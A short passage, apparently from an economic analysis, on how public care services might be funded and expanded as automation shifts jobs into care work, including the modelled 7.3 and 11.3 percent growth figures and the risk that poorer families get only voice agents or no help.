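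Public services could still grow despite the shortfall. In the same scenario, they could expand by 7.3 percent without widening the deficit, while people would want them to expand by 11.3 percent. Governments could pay for the rest by taxing capital more or by letting pensions and other benefits grow more slowly than the economy. However, the model assumes that everyone who loses a job finds another. If many people became unemployed, governments would collect less tax and pay more in benefits just as those people were looking for work in care.

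If governments don't expand public care enough, families who can afford private care may pay for it. Care jobs would still grow, but more of the new workers would look after people with money, and poorer families would be more likely to get a voice agent or no help.
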